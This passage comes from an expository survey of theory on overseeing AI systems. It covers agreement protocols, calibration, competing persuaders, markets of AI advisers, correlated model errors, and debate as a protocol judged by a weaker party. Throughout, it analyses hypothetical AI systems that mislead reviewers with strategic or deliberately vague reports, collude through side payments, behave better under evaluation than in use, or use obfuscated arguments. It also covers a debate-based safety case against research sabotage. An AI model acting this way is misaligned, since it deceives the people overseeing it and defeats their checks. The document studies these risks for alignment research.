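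This conclusion depends on how far human values can be compressed. Under the bound, some scoring functions and priors require this much communication, but ours may not. If a few principles explain most of people's judgements, agreeing on those principles settles many objectives at once. A language model might also have already absorbed most of the necessary information from its training text. Commenters on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of the work, debate this point. One side argues that the bound applies wherever the bits are obtained, including in pretraining. The other replies that 30 trillion tokens of text already supply about 10¹⁵ bits, so some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both can be right, because the bound counts bits from existing text the same as bits that take up an expert's time, although overseers are short only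 of expert time.

When agents have limited computing power and must learn about each other by sampling, the time needed can grow exponentially with *D*. Rare states cause the difficulty. Suppose a system and its overseers disagree only about states that together have a probability of one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. Nayebi infers that reward hacking (scoring well on the measured objective in unintended ways) is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, and that oversight should focus on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous.

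The practical advice seems right, but "inevitable" goes further than the theorem, which shows that sampling will miss some disagreements. Whether a system exploits them depends on how it behaves in those states, which the model does not describe. The agents in this framework agree about expected scores, but nothing makes them act on what they have agreed. An AI system could predict exactly how people would rate its honesty and still deceive them. Nayebi deliberately assumes cooperative agents, reasoning that if agreement is hard to reach even for them, strategic misreporting can only make it harder. That supports using the lower bounds as warnings, but it also means that the upper bound gives no assurance about a system with its own aims.

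### Calibration instead of Bayesian reasoning

Neither people nor language models can carry out the calculations that Aumann's theorem assumes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a condition that one can check against past forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Conversation calibration* is slightly stricter, because the forecasts must also be right on average given what the other party has just said. For instance, among the days when the reviewer said 0.4 and the AI system answered 0.7, 70% of the changes must prove sound. The same must hold for every pair of numbers and each round of the conversation.

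The parties discuss a new case each day and learn the true outcome afterward. If both are conversation-calibrated, over enough days they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This matches Aaronson's limit without requiring the parties to share a prior, or even to have one. Bayesians with a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated, so his theorem follows as a special case.

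A small example shows why disagreement leads to lower error. Suppose the reviewer predicts 0.4 every day and is right on average. The system predicts 0.7 on half the days and 0.1 on the other half, and is calibrated in both cases. Her average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The system's is half of 0.7 × 0.3 plus half of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.15. The reduction of 0.09 is the square of the gap between their predictions. Each round in which the parties differ noticeably must therefore reduce their error, and this cannot go on for long because the error cannot fall below zero.

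Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into a conversation partner that is approximately calibrated against whoever it talks to. It is harder to guarantee that the human is calibrated. If only the AI system is calibrated, each of its replies is still at least as accurate on average as the number the human has just given, but the human's next reply may be less accurate again, and the two may never agree.

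In another version, the reviewer and the system each name only the action they think best, which people may find easier than giving a probability. They stop when each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, however many possible outcomes there are. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. Both limits are far more than a busy reviewer would accept, but they are worst cases. The method also extends to more than two parties if they all argue in good faith, but advisers with rival aims need a different analysis.

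Good faith matters even between two parties, because calibration does not prevent deliberate vagueness. The earlier AI system, which commits to calling every sound change and 3 in 7 unsound ones "sound", could instead report a probability of 0.5 for the changes it would have called "sound" and 0 for the rest. Half of the first group are sound and none of the second are, so the system is perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer with no evidence of her own agrees with it at once. Her squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.15, as the theorem guarantees. But, as before, her decisions are no better than with no report. An overseer who audits a system's calibration should therefore also measure how well its forecasts separate good cases from bad ones.

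The method also needs a record of outcomes to calibrate against. No such record exists if nobody ever finds out whether an approved change contained a hidden flaw, and these are often the cases that worry overseers most.

### When agreement also pools the evidence

The two files with matching formats show that exchanging opinions can fail when evidence is complementary, because neither file is informative about the answer without the other. Economists call two pieces of evidence substitutes when each becomes less valuable once the other is known. Frongillo and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under a condition of this kind, parties who agree arrive at the answer they would have reached by sharing all their evidence.

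*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) weakens that condition and adds a guarantee that holds for any prior. Two Bayesians who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear forecast from their combined evidence, meaning the best one that adds up a separate contribution from each piece. If the answer depends on the total of what the two have seen, they must find it when they agree. In the example of the two files, the best linear forecast is 1/2 whatever the files contain, so the guarantee does not rule out their useless agreement. An overseer might use this result to judge when exchanging estimates is enough. Exchanging estimates should work fairly well when clues add up, but when the danger lies in a combination of individually harmless facts, the parties need to show each other the facts themselves.

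*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that parties who repeatedly state only the action they think is best may need arbitrarily many bits to solve problems that a short exchange of well-chosen messages could solve. It offers a different protocol that works under weaker assumptions than those in *Collaborative Prediction* and similar work.

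Other researchers do not aim for agreement. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the human proposes a shortlist of possible answers and the AI system revises it. The system should rarely remove the correct answer from her list, and should often add it when she has missed it. This aim is more cautious than agreement because it protects her from being talked out of a correct answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to a dialogue and makes no assumption about how the human changes her mind. The 2025 paper cites some evidence that the format helps, from experiments in which people given a set of possible answers were more accurate than people given a single one.

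It is not yet known whether the probabilities that language models state are fit for this use. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) examines this question with language models that solve mazes together and tell each other their beliefs about the possible moves. It identifies conversation calibration as the condition under which another agent can rely on a model's stated probabilities. Earlier work that it reviews found that language models' estimates of their own correctness can be informative but depend on question format and model size. A system calibrated under one prompt may therefore need testing again under another.

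### False reports, different priors and different meanings

The commit example shows that the procedure offers little protection against lies. If the AI system had opened by announcing 0, the reviewer would have caught the lie, because 0 points to commits 7, 8 and 9 and her own evidence excludes all three. But if the system had told the truth at first and then announced 1 on its second turn, she would have concluded that the bug was in commit 4, and nothing she knew would have contradicted this. The two would have appeared to agree that a false claim had probability 1, so agreement is not a sign of honesty. As with cheap talk, she needs some other reason to think that the system gains nothing by misleading her.

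Honest parties with different priors can disagree permanently. Suppose the reviewer's prior for "sound" is 0.3 and the AI system's is 0.6, and both see the change pass the test suite that lets through one unsound change in five. Her posterior is about 0.68 and the system's is about 0.88. Announcing these posteriors, however many times, changes neither of them, because both parties already have the same evidence. Nayebi's agents deal with different priors by exchanging messages until some common prior fits all their beliefs. That requires messages that keep narrowing down the possible states, and the announcements here rule out no further states.

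Aaronson discusses an argument, which he credits to Cowen and Hanson, that people should not accept differences in their priors as final. The reasoning is that two people presumably had the same prior before something caused their priors to differ, so the difference comes from experience. This argument is weaker for a person and an AI system, which have no shared starting point. Two copies of one language model come much closer to having a common prior, but Aaronson's guarantee covers states drawn from the prior that the parties share. If that prior is wrong, the copies may agree quickly on a wrong answer.

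The parties must also be talking about the same event. An AI system might give a probability of 0.9 that a change is "sound", meaning that it passes its tests, while the reviewer takes "sound" to mean safe to release. Aaronson observes that a common prior would, in principle, cover every reading of an ambiguous sentence, so the intended meaning becomes one more unknown fact. This helps only if the reviewer has thought of the other reading. If only 60% of the changes rated 0.9 proved safe, a reviewer with a record of outcomes could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the AI system meant something different or was overconfident.

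Many requests have no outcome to check. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) give the example of someone who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". She wants bold shapes and less text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both readings fit her words. If she replies "make it less childish", the system may change the wrong thing, because she is correcting the poster and not the system's interpretation of her request.

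The framework describes each side's interpretation as a conceptual frame. A frame lists the relevant attributes (such as colour or amount of text), the preferred value of each, how they depend on one another, what constraints apply and which attributes matter most. It also includes an overall picture of the task, such as whether the poster resembles a birthday invitation or a museum display. Two collaborators are conceptually misaligned if their frames differ in ways that affect the task. They use "alignment moves" to reach enough agreement for the task, without needing identical frames. These moves can change the situation, the reasoning used to interpret it or the frame itself. For example, the system might list colour, lettering and imagery as the attributes it is using. The requester could then add the amount of text, put readability above novelty, or ask for something more like a museum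 poster.

Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework from cognitive science, existing interfaces and more than 200 hours of discussion, and illustrate it with teaching materials, creative coding and argumentative writing. Despite its name, it is a way of designing interactions, not a game in the mathematical sense. The players have moves and get feedback but have no payoffs, so the framework has no equilibria and cannot show whether a system would gain by misdescribing its own interpretation. Subramonyam and colleagues also don't assume that the frame a system displays faithfully reflects its internal workings. A requester can therefore correct the displayed frame and still get cartoons, and she won't know whether the correction worked until she sees the next poster.

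## Advice from several AI systems with different aims

In the code review, an AI system that commits to a reporting rule can get 60% of changes approved, while the reviewer scores 0.7, no more than she would with no reports. Suppose she now consults two AI systems, an advocate that scores 1 when she approves a change and a critic that scores 1 when she rejects it. Both know whether the change is sound and commit to a reporting rule.

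If the advocate keeps its old rule, half of the changes it calls "sound" are unsound, and she approves them all. The critic gains by exposing the unsound ones, which cuts approvals from 60% to 30%. It can gain still more by being vague. If it objects to all the unsound changes in this group and to 29 in 30 of the sound ones, an objection leaves her posterior that a change is sound just below one half, and she approves only 1% of changes. The advocate then does better by revealing which changes are sound. The critic gains by separating any mixed group she would approve, and the advocate gains by separating any she would reject. In equilibrium no mixed group remains, so she approves exactly the 30% of changes that are sound and scores 1.

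### When rivals reveal more

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competition can increase or decrease what senders reveal, depending on which signals each of them can send. It identifies a condition on those signals under which rivals, whatever their aims, never reveal less than they would if they chose their rules together. The code review meets this condition because each system can add any detail to what the other reveals and neither can take anything back. The review would not meet it if the critic could only run the earlier, imperfect test suite.

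The advisers' aims matter as well as their number. If the reviewer consulted two advocates, the 3-in-7 rule would still be an equilibrium, since neither would gain by revealing more. Full revelation would be an equilibrium too, because once one system reveals everything, the other cannot hide anything. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that a fully revealing equilibrium always exists when the senders' interests are directly opposed. The example of the two advocates shows that the existence of such an equilibrium does not guarantee full revelation, because the advisers may settle on a different one that suits them better.

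People behave roughly as the theory predicts. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two competing senders together revealed more information than a single sender did, and receivers earned more. The competing senders still did not reveal everything.

### Two advisers and two quantities

Without commitment, a second adviser can also help. If the operator who allots computing time consults two AI systems that both want more than the job needs, she can believe the lower report. Neither system then gains by exaggerating alone, because she would believe the other's honest report. This equilibrium, due to Krishna and Morgan, is fragile because a system can gain by exaggerating if there is any chance that the other has overestimated the job. The two could also agree to exaggerate together, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

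In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) showed that when a decision has more than one dimension, two senders can usually reveal everything they know, however far their interests are from the receiver's.

Suppose a job needs *t* = 5 units of computing time and *m* = 3 of memory. System A wants the operator to allot 2 more units of time and 1 more of memory than the job needs. System B wants 1 more unit of time and 1 less of memory. Each system's loss is the squared distance between the actual allotment and the one it wants. The operator asks B for 2*t* + *m*, the combination A most wants to raise, and A for *t* − *m*, the combination B most wants to raise. If both answer honestly, B reports 13 and A reports 2, and she works out that *t* = 5 and *m* = 3.

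Neither system gains by lying. Once B has reported 13, A's answer can only move the allotment along the line 2*t* + *m* = 13. A's ideal is 7 and 4, and the nearest point on that line is 5 and 3, the truth. The same holds for B, whose ideal is 6 and 2. The size of the biases doesn't matter. If A wanted 200 extra units of time and 100 of memory, the truth would still be the nearest point on its line. The method fails only if both biases lie along the same line, because the operator then has only one combination to ask about.

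The working-paper version, Battaglini (1999), shows that this equilibrium survives small mistakes by the experts. With squared losses, the experts also have no joint lie that both would stick to. Neither expert needs to know exactly what the other wants, but everyone must know the direction of each bias. A moderate error about A's aims causes a moderate error in the allotment. Suppose the operator is wrong about A, which really wants 2 extra units of time and no extra memory. If B keeps reporting 13, A's best response leads her to allot 5.4 units of time and 2.2 of memory.

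Full revelation is harder to achieve when the possible states are limited. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst favours education and the other the military. Following Battaglini, she would ask each about the item that the other favours. But a false report can make the two figures add up to more than the budget. She then knows that someone has lied but not who, and she must still decide how to divide the money. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no decision deters both analysts from lying, and full revelation is impossible. It remains possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to at most half the greatest distance between two possible states.

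Someone supervising AI systems could split a question so that no system reports on the part it has a stake in. As with a single adviser, this works only if the supervisor knows each system's aims.

### A market of misaligned systems

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) studies a user who needs to know how the available AI systems behave but not what their objectives are. It uses a multi-leader Stackelberg game, in which several leaders commit to their strategies before a follower responds. The leaders are AI providers, and each commits to a conversation rule that specifies its system's next message given any conversation so far. The intended example is deploying a language model with fixed weights. The user sees all the rules and decides how to question the systems and how to act on their answers. Chance then draws the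 state, the user's private information and the information that all the AI systems share. The user talks to each system separately for a fixed number of rounds, then chooses an action. The action and the state together determine everyone's payoff.

The main assumption concerns the market as a whole. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be provider *i*'s. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

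|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every action and state.

Geometrically, her payoff function is, up to a constant, within ε of the convex hull of the providers' payoff functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical systems, each biased towards its sponsor's drugs. Every system may be badly biased, but the biases cancel in the average because each drug has only one maker.

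The code review example can show the same thing with two systems, an advocate and a critic. Suppose each system's payoff is the reviewer's score, plus 2 for the advocate if she approves or plus 2 for the critic if she rejects. Their average payoff is always her score plus 1, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

| What the reviewer learns | Her score | Advocate's payoff | Critic's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
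| Nothing, so she rejects everything | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| The advocate's 3-in-7 report | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| The truth | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The advocate alone would choose the 3-in-7 rule, and the critic alone would reveal nothing. She would score 0.7 in either case. Neither outcome is stable when both are in the market, because the critic would get 2.4 instead of 1.5 by replacing the 3-in-7 rule with the truth, and the advocate would get 1.6 instead of 0.7 by replacing silence with the truth.

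Now suppose both systems gain the extra 2 from approval. Every weighted average of their payoffs then has the same skew, and the best choice of *c* leaves ε = 1. Each system gets 1.9 from the 3-in-7 rule but only 1.6 from telling the truth, so neither has a reason to reveal more, and adding more systems with the same payoffs would not help.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The pure advocate and critic at the start of this section, who did not care about the reviewer's score, revealed everything even though they do not meet the condition for any ε below one half.

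### What the theorems guarantee

Collina and colleagues compare the user's payoff with *V*, the most she could get from a single system that shared her aims completely. Their proofs consider what would happen if one provider switched to the rule that such a system would follow. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. If the result is the same whichever provider switches, the weighted average of their payoffs does not rise either, and it tracks the user's payoff to within ε before and after the switch. The switch could therefore raise her payoff by at most 2ε, so she already had at least *V* − 2ε.

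The three main theorems make sure in different ways that it does not matter who switches.

| What the user does | What the theorem assumes besides the market condition | Her payoff in every equilibrium is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the systems and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned system could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the systems know | *V* − 2ε |
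| Honestly reports her estimate of each action's value, then chooses at random, favouring actions with higher estimates | Her information and the systems' are substitutes, as in Frongillo and colleagues' result on agreement | The best possible payoff, minus 2ε, an estimation error and log(number of actions)/λ |
| Evaluates all the systems, then uses only the best one | Nothing | *V* − 2ε |

In the middle row, she chooses at random, and λ measures how strongly she favours the better actions. A small difference in her estimates therefore changes her behaviour only slightly, so roughly the same thing happens whichever provider informs her. But with two actions, the formula requires nearly 8 quadrillion rounds of conversation to guarantee estimates within 0.05 in 95% of cases. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations might need far fewer, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

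The guarantee for choosing a single system is the most useful, since organisations often test several products and sign one contract. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) had also analysed a receiver who hears only one of several competing senders, in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*. According to Collina and colleagues, that earlier result requires each sender to have some chance of sharing the receiver's aims exactly, while their own result does not.

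The providers must also take account of one another. In the first code-review example, suppose the advocate and the critic each choose a rule as if they were the only adviser. The critic says nothing, because the reviewer rejects by default, and the advocate uses its 3-in-7 rule. The reviewer hears both and still scores 0.7. Collina and colleagues prove the general point with an example in which a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. When each lawyer ignores the other, the judge gets 5/3 on average instead of 2. Asking several chatbots the same question therefore does not bring the benefits of competition if their developers trained each one without regard to the others.

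### Tests of the market condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AI systems can match a user more closely than any one of them. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 rephrasings of a prompt and treated each version as a separate adviser. The advisers rated 1,000 moral scenarios, and the "user" was the same model with the original prompt. The advisers also rated films, with average human ratings as the user. The researchers fitted non-negative weights to the advisers' ratings and tested the weighted mix on cases left out of the fitting. Its squared error was lower than the best single adviser's by about 52% for the moral scenarios and about 75% for the films. A plain average of the advisers' ratings did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser.

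A third test used survey answers from people and from nine language models. The best mix of models again came closer to individual respondents than any one model did, and adding models generally helped.

These results support the idea that a mix has a lower average error than its members, but the theorems depend on ε, the largest error over all actions and states. A mix could halve the average error and still be far off in the few cases where the user most needs good advice. The moral scenarios are also a favourable test, because the user and the advisers were the same language model.

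Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six systems in which the user picks one. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equalled the bound. Adding a second system usually helped the user considerably. An algorithm chose the providers' rules, so the simulations test the theory but are not evidence about how companies or language models behave.

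### What the providers and the user must do

Independent errors are one possible source of market alignment. If every developer aims at the user's payoff function and misses at random, the average of many attempts should come close to it. Collina and colleagues calculate that, with two actions and two states, about 254 systems are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with probability 95%. There are far fewer leading developers than that. Averaging over more systems would also not remove an error that all developers share.

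If the condition holds exactly, collusion that makes every provider better off also helps the user, because the user's payoff rises with the weighted average of the providers' payoffs. Side payments can change this. Suppose the advocate gains an extra 4 from approval and the critic only an extra 0.5 from rejection. The condition still holds, with weights of 1/9 and 8/9. Moving from the truth to the 3-in-7 rule raises the advocate's payoff by 0.9 and lowers the critic's by 0.45, so the advocate could pay the critic 0.6 to keep quiet. Both would gain, and the reviewer's score would fall from 1 to 0.7.

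Providers in the model care about what the user does even when she uses a rival's system. Real providers also earn money when she chooses theirs, and this incentive could help her. If the two systems that both gain 2 from approval also compete for a fee of 1, paid to whichever she selects, each can win the fee by being slightly more truthful than the other, and the only stable outcome is the truth. But a system could also win the fee by behaving better in her evaluation than in use.

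The user must also know every conversation rule, form correct beliefs from what she hears, and respond optimally. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally implausible, and that finding the providers' equilibrium is hard even in simpler games. They add that commitment is a less reasonable assumption for agents that remember and adapt between sessions. Such agents would bring back the problems of cheap talk.

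### How different language models really are

In the theory, errors shared by all the AI systems lower *V*, though the market condition can still hold. For example, if every system overlooks the same bug, competition between them cannot reveal it. If the systems instead share a skew in their aims, *V* may be high, but nothing forces them to deliver it.

There is strong evidence that different language models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement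 may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would lead models to the same answer. Whatever the cause, the overlap matters when one model is used to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks an answer correct when it makes the same mistake.

Similar overlap appears in programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by twelve language models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

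*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If forecasters are unbiased and their errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts at that correlation reduces the squared error by only about 15%. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and at 0.2 the reduction would be 53%. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from separate research. Surprising events also produce some correlation among any set of forecasters.

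Evidence about aims is less direct, but it also points to similarity. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that the value profiles of ten language models on a standard questionnaire correlated at between 0.85 and 1, while those of 47 people varied widely. The models' choices in concrete scenarios were even more alike. Their average profile was close to the human average, so a user with typical values might do well with any of them, but a user with unusual values has more reason for concern. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 language models with survey respondents in five countries. Respondents within each country differed greatly, while the models mostly favoured secular and self-expressive values, though some shifted towards traditional values in Hindi. For someone with strongly traditional values, several of these models may give advice biased in the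 same direction, with no opposing view.

These studies measure general values, and commercial skews could vary more. Providers that each favour their own products resemble the doctor's example. But they all gain when people rely more on AI systems, so their advice about whether to use one at all could be skewed in the same direction.

A supervisor can create opposed aims herself, rather than rely on the market for them, by rewarding one system for finding faults in another's work. Debate before a judge and some schemes for scoring AI systems against each other develop this approach further. Giving one language model two different prompts is easier, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that deployment context shifts models' preferences substantially. But a critic created this way still has the advocate's blind spots. It may also lack a real incentive to find faults, since Zhou and Ackerman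 found that language models do not work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. To test the critic, the supervisor can plant known faults in some changes and count how many the critic reports that the advocate left out.

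## Debates and proofs judged by a weaker party

A supervisor who rewards one AI system for finding faults in another's work still has to decide which system is right, and she may understand the work less well than either. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, has exact results about how a weak party can test the claims of a much stronger party it has no reason to trust.

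### Proofs in the form of a conversation

An *interactive proof* is an exchange between a prover, which claims that something is true, and a verifier, which has less computing power and must accept or reject the claim. In an example from Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the prover submits a program with a specification and claims that the program meets it. A proof system is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability. It is *sound* if no prover has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

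In a standard textbook example, a reviewer questions an AI system to check a claim she could not work out herself. Suppose the system claims that two large network diagrams show different networks, not one network with two sets of labels, and the reviewer cannot tell. She secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles its labels and asks the system which diagram she started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough system always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either diagram, so the system can only guess, and its chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The reviewer learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim, because she already knew the answers to her questions. Computer scientists call such a proof zero-knowledge.

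Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can check a very wide range of computations by questioning a single prover in this way. But the theorem applies only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that it no longer holds when a computation depends on a "black box" whose workings nobody can write down, such as a person's judgement of whether a clause in a contract is clear. Verification can still work in such cases if two provers compete.

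### A dispute over 1,024 steps

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

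Some disputes are about provable claims. Suppose an AI system called Alice states what a computer's memory contains after a program has run for 1,024 steps, and another called Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to check only one step.

Alice must now state what the memory contains after step 512. If her final result is false, one half of the run starts from a true state and ends in a false one. This is the second half if her midpoint is true and the first half if it is false. Bob names that half, and Alice states its midpoint. They repeat this, halving the disputed stretch each round, until one step remains after ten rounds. The judge applies the program's rule to the state before that step and checks whether the result matches the state Alice claimed.

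If Alice lied about the result and Bob chose correctly each time, the last step fails the check and he wins. If she told the truth throughout, the last step passes whatever Bob chose, so her best plan is to state the true result at the start. If a run contained one error and the judge instead checked a random step, the judge would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Each extra round of debate doubles the number of steps the judge can handle, so 20 rounds are enough for a million steps.

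A computation is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using *memory* that grows no faster than such a power, however long it runs. The computation may take exponentially many steps, but repeated halving reduces them to one in polynomially many rounds, and each message only needs to describe the contents of the memory. Debate with optimal play therefore lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE.

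Irving and colleagues prove this by writing the debate as a formula. Alice's claim about a question *q* is true exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The formula means that Alice can make a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula of this kind in which *H* runs in polynomial time. With fewer statements, the judge can decide fewer problems.

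| What the judge hears | Questions she can decide |
|---|---|
| Only the question | Those she can answer herself (the class P) |
| One statement from Alice | Those with a solution she can check (NP) |
| Alice's statement and Bob's reply | Those where she can check an objection to a solution (Σ₂P) |
| Polynomially many statements | PSPACE |

The judge does not have to read the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any question efficient debate can decide, the number of places she has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

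Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies, because no real AI system can solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels revealed to it. With six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could pick any of the nine wrong digits. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. The debaters could select pixels but not fake them, so the judge had verifiable evidence, which is easier to judge than free speech.

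### Debaters that cannot run the whole computation

In the 1,024-step dispute, Bob has to know the true state at every midpoint, so he has to run the program himself. He can run 1,024 steps, but no real system could run a computation of exponential length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore defined *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater can win in polynomial time even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

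In one simple version, Alice writes out all the steps of a computation, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the computation is. The debaters can also cross-examine each other by questioning a copy of the opponent that has not seen the debate. A liar then has to give consistent answers across copies that cannot communicate.

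People's judgments differ, so another version lets Alice state how likely a person is to agree with each step. For example, she might exclude a study from a review of whether caffeine helps students learn because, she claims, three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

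The number of ratings grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small changes in the individual judgements. It does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol draws about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. Constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, so fewer ratings might be enough.

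Doubly-efficient debate also can handle fewer problems than the original method. Alice must produce a complete argument that people could check given enough time. For a large code change, this would mean explaining in advance how and why every part works. The debaters must also predict human judgements accurately.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by debating only one part of a claim at a time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a code change. A critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The change's author traces the function, and the critic disputes the result of one library call. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up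 the version without understanding the rest of the code.

However, a dishonest debater can divide a claim so that nobody can find the false part. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. One of her ten statements must be false. If Bob can only guess which, he challenges a true one nine times in ten, and Alice wins. The judge can't side with Bob just because he says there is a flaw somewhere, since he could say that about a sound argument too. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in debates between people.

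*Prover-estimator debate* no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into parts as before, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part to debate next and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to any error she exposes and loses if she gets its direction wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

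In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each has a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. She could profit only by finding the false statement more often than chance, but then Bob could have used the same ability to improve his estimates. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly testing his probabilities against Alice's attempts to find errors in them and correcting them until she can no longer gain much. Alice also earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate, so her best remaining plan is to answer correctly.

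Bob can doubt everything, which could also defeat a true argument, so the protocol needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, which makes the argument 4-stable. If a conclusion instead requires ten statements to all be true, a 10% doubt about each can make it certainly false, so ρ is 10. The judge may reject a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it. Honest estimators can still defeat false claims, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects this.

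The protocol saves effort only when a conclusion draws on many pieces of evidence and no small group of them is decisive. It saves none in the 1,024-step dispute. An honest Alice can be sure of a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debate divides the claim. Here ρ is 2 and *d* is 10, so she is sure of only 1/2,048. Bob must keep a dishonest Alice's extra gains below that amount, and his computing effort grows with the inverse square of the gain he allows, so it increases by a factor of more than four million. Running the program would take far less computation.

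### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The developer would have to show that training has made the agent good at debate, that good debaters are mostly honest, that continued training keeps the agent honest in use, and that this use can tolerate a few errors. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

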